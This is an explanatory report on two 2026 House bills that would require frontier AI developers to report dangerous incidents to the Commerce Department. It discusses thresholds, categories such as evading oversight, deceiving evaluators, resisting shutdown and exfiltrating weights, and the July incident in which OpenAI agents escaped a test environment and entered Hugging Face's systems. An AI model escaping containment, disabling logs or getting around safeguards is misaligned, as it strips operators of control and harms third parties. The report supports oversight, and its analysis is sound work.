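# Mandatory Reporting of Dangerous AI Incidents to the US Department of Commerce

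## What US law requires now and what Congress has proposed

US federal law does not yet require reporting of dangerous AI incidents. Two 2026 House bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* and the *FRONTIER Act*, would require it. Under either bill, a company that builds very capable AI systems would have a few days to tell the Department of Commerce after learning, for example, that an intruder had stolen one of them or that one had escaped its operators' control.

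A developer that finds alarming behaviour in its own tests generally has no federal duty to tell anyone. According to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), the gap covers cases with no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no industry-specific reporting rule. They wrote in September, and Congress has not passed a law to close the gap since then. California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own incident reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers to disclose incidents, but its instruction is not a statute.

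A few terms come up throughout. A *frontier model* is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The FRONTIER Act replaces the loose sense with a number: more than 10^26 computing operations spent on training. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve, and those numbers are the *model weights*. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without asking its developer, so both bills treat theft of the weights as something to report. (Their definitions differ a little. In the AI Incident Reporting Act, weights are whatever internal parts suffice to reproduce or run the model. In the FRONTIER Act, each trained number is a "model weight" by itself.)

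An *AI agent* is a model connected through software to tools that let it run commands or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. An *evaluation* is a test of a model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Others give the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a safeguard that is easy to switch off, and record whether it does. Dangerous behaviour can first appear in an evaluation inside the company, before anyone outside has lost anything, but existing law mostly applies only after a loss.

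### Duties that may apply anyway

Suppose an agent being evaluated on an isolated network switches off the log that records its actions, and the engineers notice the next morning. Which laws would require the company to report the incident?

The best-known federal rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. A public company that suffers a cybersecurity incident must decide whether the incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would care about it. If it is, the company has four business days to disclose the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company and its finances, according to Merken and Scarcella. The rule almost certainly doesn't cover the disabled log, because nobody broke in and investors have lost nothing. It also wouldn't cover a company with no publicly traded securities. Even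 where the rule applies, it produces information for shareholders, and a company could comply without explaining why its model behaved as it did.

State breach-notification laws don't help much either. All 50 states require companies to notify individuals, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. There is no comprehensive federal equivalent. A leak of users' names and financial details could well trigger the state laws, but a theft of model weights ordinarily wouldn't, because weights are not personal records, even though losing them may be far worse for national security.

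Federal statutes add duties in sectors such as health care and finance, again triggered by compromised personal information. These duties fall on the company that was breached. If an AI developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital has to notify its patients and will describe the records it lost, but it may know very little about the model involved.

Two other agencies can act without receiving a report. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misrepresenting an AI system's safety by concealing known dangers. The Justice Department could bring fraud, securities or computer-crime charges and argue that a company recklessly created a system that broke the law. These powers give companies a reason to be careful about what they claim and release, but neither requires them to report a dangerous incident to the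 federal government when they discover it.

If the agent instead left the isolated network and entered another company's servers, as OpenAI said its agents did to the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026, several of these laws might apply to one or both companies. By then, however, it would be too late for an early warning.

One federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, looks much closer to what the AI bills propose. It directs operators of essential services, such as power and water, to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Congress outlined that duty and left an agency to supply the details through *rulemaking*, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, observed that four years after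 passage there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The group raised the example while criticising a proposed framework for frontier AI that used the phrase "critical safety incident". The same concern applies to any bill that leaves key terms to be defined later, because years may pass before anyone knows exactly what to report.

### Commerce's first attempt, in 2024

The Commerce Department has tried to collect information from AI developers before. On 9 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced a proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have required developers of the most powerful models and largest computing clusters to report on their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers probe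 a model for dangerous abilities. The bureau's examples of such abilities were helping with cyberattacks and making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The bureau proposed to amend its regulations for surveys of the defence industrial base, the companies the military depends on. It had run a pilot survey of AI earlier that year. The legal authority for such surveys comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had told Commerce to use that power on AI developers. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal never took effect.

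Its fate says something about why the present proposals are bills. A new president can withdraw an executive order in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. (A statute that relies on a willing agency has its own weaknesses, as the cyber law shows.)

The 2024 rule also asked for a different kind of information. It would have required companies to report every quarter, whether or not anything had gone wrong, whereas an incident report is due only after something happens. If the engineers find the disabled log in early February, a quarterly filing might mention it in April as one red-team result among many, and only if someone at Commerce had thought to ask about that sort of behaviour. An incident report would arrive within days, while the same model might still be running elsewhere in the company.

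Quarterly reports let an official track a slow rise in a dangerous ability even if it never produces a single reportable event, and a missing filing is itself a signal. If a company files only after incidents, the official can't easily tell whether silence means that nothing happened, that the company failed to notice an incident, or that it decided the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

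Under the FRONTIER Act, the larger developers would send Commerce a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, at least every three months unless they agreed on another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer would also have to report individual incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would not require regular filings, but it would treat the finding that a model has certain dangerous capabilities as a reportable event.

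### The two House bills

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The bill deals only with reporting. Commerce would designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and those developers would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour, security breaches and capabilities.

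In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the congressman's office said that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong." Moran said the bill would give the government the information it needs to act quickly. He also wants AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that early warning lets leaders respond to a small incident before it grows into a larger threat.

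Moran's announcement gives no reason for proposing the reporting duty in a stand-alone bill rather than as part of a wider law. The closest thing to a reason comes from a supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who praised the bill for giving the government a window into dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate." One advantage of a narrow bill, whether or not it influenced Moran, is that members of Congress can vote for it without first settling who should audit AI companies, when the government may stop a release, or what happens to state law. The drawback is that Commerce would learn of a danger without gaining any new power over the model itself, because the bill's enforcement powers serve only to make companies report.

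The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act), H.R. 9925, is a much larger bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released in early June and which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

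The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident, the bill's term for four kinds of serious event, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Incident reporting is a small part of the bill, which would also require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and pay for yearly outside audits. The very largest would also have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so the department would have some means of acting on the reports it receives.

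In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's six sponsors gave varying reasons for supporting it. Obernolte wants rules that keep pace with the technology without undermining American innovation. Franklin likes that the bill covers few companies and spares startups. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but a first step that could pass. Houchin made the most direct argument for incident reporting. She said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (evidently the intrusion at Hugging Face), and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The bill would only partly address her concern, because incident reports would go to Commerce in confidence, without being made public,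 and Congress would receive a yearly summary without company names.

Trahan and Peters instead stressed the need for a single national standard in place of what Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork". The legal tool is *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting), and Trahan's summary cites the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of the kind of law the bill addresses. The bill's central bargain seems to be that developers accept federal oversight in return for a single set of rules. Moran's bill has no comparable clause. It would shield reports from state public-records laws and limit how states could use them, but states could still require their own reports.

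Neither bill's reporting duty would take effect immediately. Moran's bill would cover no company until Commerce wrote regulations designating models and developers, which it would have 180 days to do. The FRONTIER Act sets more in statute, including the computing threshold and the kinds of incident, but Commerce would still have 180 days to set up the required confidential channel for reports. Any further regulations would require public notice and comment. Judging by the 2022 cyber law, the FRONTIER Act has the better chance of producing reports on time because it leaves less to rulemaking, though its fixed threshold may also become outdated sooner.

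### Status in Congress

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced. LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, showed no further action on the bill by early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Moran's bill also went to committee.

Supporters have pressed the House to act quickly. On 16 September, Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan group that called on House leaders to act at once, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. After the consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act, Trahan described "a race against the clock" and said Congress had to act before the next major incident, in a statement kept by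 Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases. Another proposal followed on 19 November, when Beyer and Reps. Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline for a separate AI safety law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents the outline as a plan for legislation, not yet a bill.

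Senate negotiators spent September discussing a different idea, a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The department would get this information only on request, not through regular filings or incident reports, so the provision would work only when an official already suspected a problem. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both of those provisions are the subject of large disputes.

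By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Cruz and the Democratic negotiator, Sen. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, agreed that the committee would not act before the November election. Any markup, where the committee amends a bill and votes on it, would therefore have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. On 7 October the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published six principles for governing frontier AI as a framework for later legislation, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

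The 119th Congress is in its lame-duck weeks and ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. Moran, Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, under new numbers and before committees with some new members.

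## Which models and developers would have to report

The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department decide who must report, while the FRONTIER Act would set a numerical threshold in the statute.

The bill Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives tells the Secretary of Commerce to decide who must report by setting "capability or other thresholds." The Secretary would consult developers, other agencies and outside experts, and would have to give "particular weight" to whether a model can engage in reportable activity, the bill's term for what companies must report, such as evading human control or materially helping someone build a weapon. A model that could break into power-grid software would therefore be a strong candidate, even if it cost little to train. But Commerce could also use computing power, spending or something else, because the bill says "or other."

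The discovery of a dangerous capability could both bring a model under the bill and be the first thing its developer has to report. If Commerce names particular models, a company that finds such a capability in an unnamed one would not have to report it until Commerce amends its rule. If Commerce instead sets general criteria, the company would have seven days to report the same discovery. The bill seems to permit either approach, and general criteria would work much better. Even then, the bill itself does not require a company to run the tests that would show whether its model meets them.

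The FRONTIER Act defines a *foundation model* as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations. A specialised model for designing proteins would presumably stay outside the bill at any size, because it is not general. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents, even if it has no revenue or product.

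### A worked example

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

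6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4% below the threshold, so if the company stopped there, it would not have to report incidents. But it then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. The bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so the total is 1.01 × 10^26 operations and the company is now a frontier developer.

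The result depends on whether generating the model's attempts counts as reinforcement learning. Generating them takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes about six more. If the company left out the generation, the extra computation would fall by a quarter and the total would be 9.975 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. The bill counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts. Still, a company this close to the threshold would want a rule that settles the question, and it would need to count its actual operations because the formula is only approximate.

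### The higher tiers

The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives adds two tiers above the basic one. Both depend on a company's gross revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. A company must check which tier it falls in on the first day of every month. Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Reports that Commerce would receive |
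|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; a redacted yearly audit report; a yearly statement of ownership and contacts |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also an outside assessment of its precautions at least every six months, and the company's response to each one |

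A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. One that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, where it would have to file incident reports but not quarterly summaries.

The tiers also affect how well Commerce could check an incident report. At a very large developer, a licensed outside organisation would already have access to the company's records and staff, and Commerce could order an extra assessment after an incident. That organisation would have to tell Commerce within seven days if it decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held. For a small frontier developer, Commerce might have only the company's own account.

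### Four hard cases

A company can produce a small model by *distillation*, which means training it to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the model may keep much of the larger one's ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a model's abilities in use from the training run that first produced them. The FRONTIER Act apparently would not count the larger model's training toward the small model's total, because the small model is a new model and not a modification of the larger one. The duty to report incidents covers only frontier models, so even a very large developer would not have to report the theft of the small model's weights.

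The bill does address distillation in its provision on emergency orders. If Commerce issued an order against a dangerous model, the order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. The duty to report incidents has no similar clause. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could set a capability threshold that included the small model, provided someone had tested that model.

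A company might instead fine-tune an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Suppose the developer in the worked example had stopped at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and published the weights, and a start-up then added the reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" plus whatever modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." If the start-up must include the first company's computation, it has trained a frontier model and must report incidents. If it counts only its own, it is far below the threshold, and neither company has trained a frontier model.

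The inclusive reading closes that gap but may cover too many companies. A law firm that spent a few hundred dollars adapting an open-weight model already above the threshold could become a frontier developer, though it is hardly one of "the handful of companies" that Rep. Franklin described in the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office. A minimum size for the modification would prevent this, but the bill doesn't set one. Commerce would have to write criteria for a "substantial modification", but the bill defines that term as a change in how a model is deployed, so the criteria may not settle whose computation counts.

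Moran's bill treats the law firm more sensibly. It covers someone who substantially modifies a covered model, including by fine-tuning, only if Commerce determines that the changes cause the model to meet a threshold. But the wording is awkward because a "covered model" is one that Commerce has already designated. A company that turned an undesignated, fairly harmless model into a capable hacking tool would not quite fit this clause, though it might still qualify as having developed or trained the result if Commerce's thresholds covered it.

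Neither bill exempts the original developer of an open-weight model. That developer can't see what the model does on other people's computers, but both bills tie the reporting deadline to what the developer knows or reasonably believes, so it might have to report an incident after a user or a newspaper told it about one. It is less clear whether a copy that someone else has heavily retrained still counts as the original developer's model.

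The FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers if they operate "in interstate or foreign commerce." A foreign company that sells access to American customers would very likely qualify. One that only posts free weights on a website has a better argument that it is not covered. Moran's bill covers "any person or entity" that develops a covered model, anywhere in the world, and would let Commerce investigate outside the United States where applicable law permits. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American staff or assets would be difficult, and a threat to its US business would probably be more effective in getting it to comply.

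Finally, a *deployer*, a business that uses someone else's model, may be the first to notice an incident. For example, a bank's AI agent, built on a developer's model, might disable its own activity log. Neither bill would require the bank to tell Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would let the bank use a confidential reporting channel open to the public, but Commerce would have to review only developers' reports and could ignore the rest. Moran's bill has no public channel. Under both bills, the more dependable route is for the bank to tell the developer, whose reporting deadline would then start. But a bank that feared embarrassment or a dispute with its supplier could keep quiet.

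Victims would not have to report incidents either. Hugging Face could have reported July's intrusion by OpenAI's agents through the FRONTIER Act's channel, but the Act would not have required it to. Requiring reports from every deployer would cover a very large number of businesses, many of them unable to tell a dangerous model from a badly configured one. Requiring them only to notify the developer would be less burdensome, but neither bill does this.

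### Computing power or capability

A computing threshold is attractive mainly because a company can calculate in advance whether a model will meet it, without anyone having to agree on what the finished model can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a threshold can prompt a risk assessment before training starts, and that it burdens few companies, because only a few can afford frontier training runs and they do them once or twice a year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the solution "simple and clean, albeit imprecise." The threshold uses computation as a proxy for the ability to cause harm, relying on *scaling laws*, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more training computation.

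Training computation fails as a proxy for a model's ability when that ability comes from other sources. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for *inference* (running the model after training). The FRONTIER Act's cumulative count covers much of the fine-tuning route. It does not cover inference, because a model that reasons for an hour before answering has the same training total as one that answers at once. None of the existing threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* surveyed attached any obligation to inference.

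How much this matters depends on how far extra inference can take a weak model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it, but also noted that many techniques plateau. Someone running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference might be unable to use most of it. Those plateaus were a limit of the techniques available in March 2025, so they are weak grounds for a fixed threshold.

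The same paper suggested keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The distilled model described earlier would be subject to the lower threshold if it had received that kind of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers a broader alternative, in which regulators count all the computation used to develop and run a model, and cloud companies track heavy use. It concedes that this would be more intrusive, since someone would have to learn what customers were using the computers for. This approach also seems a poor fit for incident reporting, because a harmless chatbot with enough users would eventually cross the threshold.

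A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based directly on the dangerous things a model can do. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which would give the government access to frontier models for testing, uses this kind of threshold and covers both single models and systems that combine several. But capabilities are hard to measure. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model by giving it different tools or instructions, and a company that doesn't want to be covered has a reason not to test thoroughly.

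The two measures can be combined. In comments on a draft California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) preferred computing thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. For incident reporting, the sensible combination would automatically cover every model above a computing threshold, and any model below it that showed specified dangerous capabilities. Moran's bill would allow Commerce to write that rule, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

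The case for covering more models is also stronger for incident reports than for audits. An audit costs money every year even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a company with no incidents has no incident reports to file, though it still has to watch for incidents. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold for incident reports and for the public report that must accompany each new frontier model, which makes it harder to extend only the incident requirement to more models. Congress could set a separate, lower threshold for incident reports.

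### A threshold that Commerce could only raise

Commerce would have to review the FRONTIER Act's computing and financial thresholds at least every two years. It could raise them by regulation but not lower them.

JD Supra, a legal publishing site, cites a projection that around 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, a threshold meant for a handful of companies will soon cover many more, including some whose models are unremarkable by then, which is a good reason to allow the threshold to be raised.

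But better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, then after two years a model as capable as today's 10^26 model would need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would not have to report. The bill tells Commerce to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and to set the threshold where it will cover the models that present catastrophic risk. Commerce could not follow that instruction if the evidence called for a lower threshold, because it can only raise the threshold. LawAI recommended definitions that officials can update quickly, regularly and easily, and this threshold meets that standard only when it is too low.

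The restriction protects small companies from an agency that might keep expanding its reach, and they could plan on the threshold never dropping without a vote in Congress. But being able to correct a mistake seems more valuable, particularly for a duty that requires little of companies when no incident occurs. Moran's bill would let Commerce adjust its thresholds in either direction, though a Secretary who disliked the duty could then set them so high that hardly any company had to report.

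## Model behaviour and security breaches that count as incidents

Under Moran's bill, a developer would have to report a model's attempt to escape human control even if the attempt failed and hurt nobody. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of many such attempts only if they amounted to a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. Moran's bill would almost certainly have required a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the FRONTIER Act might not have.

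### Behaviour that undermines human control

The AI Incident Reporting Act, as Moran filed it in the U.S. House of Representatives, has seven categories of reportable activity, lettered (A) to (G). Category (A) covers behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" to do any of the following:

- evade human oversight
- deceive its evaluators or operators
- circumvent safeguards
- resist shutdown or modification
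- get into tools, systems or privileges without authorisation
- otherwise undermine its operators' ability to control it reliably

An attempt counts as an incident under category (A), even if nobody outside the company loses anything. For example, if an agent switches off its activity log, the company must report it even if an engineer restores the log a minute later. Category (A) has no minimum level of seriousness, unlike the bill's categories for dangerous capabilities.

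"Expressing" is an odd choice of word. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what developers call a *chain of thought*. Suppose a model writes that its task would be easier without the monitor, and then leaves the monitor alone. The model hasn't attempted anything, so the company probably wouldn't have to report it. A model that breaks into a computer while writing that the computer is only a simulation is a harder case. Anthropic faced that problem in 2026 and changed its mind about how much weight to give the model's words.

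Category (A) doesn't depend on why the model misbehaves, either. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page for an agent to read and follow, which is called *prompt injection*. If the agent bypasses a safeguard as a result, the wording seems to cover the bypass, even though a person prompted it.

### The evaluation exception

If every evaluation that tempted a model into misbehaving led to a federal report, companies would have a reason to run fewer of them. Category (A) therefore has an exception, but it applies only when three conditions all hold:

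1. The behaviour arose "solely" through an evaluation designed to elicit it.
2. The model was not in production deployment (roughly, in everyday use).
3. The behaviour "is not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment."

In the disabled log example, if the engineers were testing the agent's programming and had no interest in logs, the first condition fails and the company must report. If they deliberately left the log easy to disable, to see what an unreleased agent would do, the first two conditions hold. The company must then decide whether the agent would do the same in a customer's office. If it would, the company must report the result even though the engineers set up the test.

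The second condition is ambiguous when a company tests a product that is already on sale. If "the model" means the product, the exception ends at launch, and every later test in which the product misbehaves becomes reportable. If it means the copy in the laboratory, the exception still applies. The second reading is more sensible because developers should keep testing after release, but the wording allows either.

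The third condition is stranger because developers run these evaluations to predict how a model will behave in use, so the better a test is, the less likely its results are to be exempt. This is reasonable, since Commerce has little use for reports of behaviour that only a contrived scenario can produce. But to apply the condition, a developer has to know whether a result is indicative of behaviour in use, and often it won't. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic called it "an open research problem" to build evaluations that give a representative picture of behaviour in deployment.

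It is unclear whether a company that is still in doubt has to report. Behaviour falls outside the category only if it "is not indicative", which suggests that the company should. But the deadline depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes, and a company that hasn't made up its mind could argue that it doesn't yet believe anything. Commerce could settle this with one sentence in its guidelines, preferably one telling companies to report when in doubt.

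### Theft and leakage of weights

Category (B) concerns the model's weights and covers actions by people as well as models. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to the weights, theft of them, or an attempted theft that it reasonably judged to have "a credible prospect" of success. (The original wording is garbled, but this seems to be what it means.) The qualification matters because any large AI company presumably faces frequent, crude break-in attempts, and Commerce doesn't need reports of those with little chance of success, such as a fraudulent email that nobody opened.

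Evidence that model weights have leaked or been materially compromised is also enough to require a report, even if the company doesn't know who was responsible. For example, the reporting period starts if an audit finds that a complete copy of the weights left the network and nobody can explain why.

Under the last part of category (B), a company would have to report behaviour "suggesting" that a model is trying to copy its own weights out of the company or to help someone else transfer them. The clause ends with the words "outside of a testing environment", which could describe either where the weights are going or where the behaviour takes place. Suppose a model under test tries to send its weights to an outside server and a filter blocks the transfer. On the first reading, the company must report the attempt. On the second, it doesn't have to report under category (B), though category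 (A) might still apply. The drafters may have meant the second reading, since category (B) has no other exception for evaluations.

### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

- **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal. No harm is necessary.
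- **Catastrophic harm:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model. No harm is necessary, and the bill gives no definition.
- **Deception:** a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. No harm is necessary, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

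So only one of the four requires actual harm, but the amount it requires is enormous. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The model must also have played one of three roles in it:

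- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or a user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

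If an agent attacked a hospital chain on its own initiative, injuring 20 patients and costing the chain $400 million, the incident would apparently not meet the harm trigger. If the attack injured more than 50 people, the Commerce Department would probably learn about it from the news before the company filed a report. The report would still give officials technical details, but little early warning.

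The weights trigger is narrower than Moran's category (B) because it leaves out attempts, but it is clearer about tampering. An intruder who steals nothing but changes a few weights so that the model misbehaves on command has plainly modified them.

A model could behave alarmingly without meeting all the conditions of the deception trigger. The victim must be the developer, so deceiving a customer or an outside evaluator doesn't count. The bill also exempts anything that happens within an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, even if the result strongly suggests that the model would do the same in use. Moran's exception would not apply to such a result. Finally, catastrophic risk must have materially increased, and judging this requires an earlier estimate. A small frontier developer might not have one, because only large frontier developers would need procedures for assessing catastrophic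 risk.

That leaves "loss of control" to cover most dangerous behaviour. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model, for instance because a copy is running on computers that the company can't reach. On a broad reading, it loses control whenever the model does something significant that its operators had forbidden. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk slightly supports the broad reading, because it includes evading the control of a single user as one way for a model to cause a disaster. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" without explaining it. The bill's section on rulemaking lets the Under Secretary set formats and procedures for reports but doesn't mention defining the phrase.

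The four triggers above come from the July bill, H.R. 9925, and a later revision may change them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pushed to add language about containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December and that the new version would no longer override stronger state laws.

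### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition that addresses loss of control much more directly. NIST is the part of Commerce that houses CAISSI. The agencies' guidance is voluntary, so the definition creates no duty to report, but Congress could adopt it.

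*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, but they can be implicit. For example, an agent that empties the company's bank account to buy more computing power causes a control incident even if nobody told it not to. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

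"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent disables a safeguard because of a prompt injection, the agencies count the action as instructed and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model that someone has deliberately built or altered to misbehave on a hidden signal. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, because the first is defined by its source, the AI system, and the second by its target, a computer system or its information. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving machinery or making payments without authorisation.

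A model's weights could leave a company because a human thief copies them, an agent copies them on an attacker's instructions, or an agent copies them without instruction from anyone. Both bills would very likely require a report in all three cases, but only the last is a control incident. The agencies' definition could therefore replace a reporting law's clause about model behaviour, but not its clause about stolen weights.

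Distinguishing security breaches from model misbehaviour is useful because the remedies differ. A company can respond to a breach by shutting the attacker out, but if its model misbehaved by itself, it has to retrain the model or confine it better. Investigators may need days to find out which happened, so a reporting law should require a report of any serious loss of control and let the company add the cause later.

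### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to stay off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached it anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

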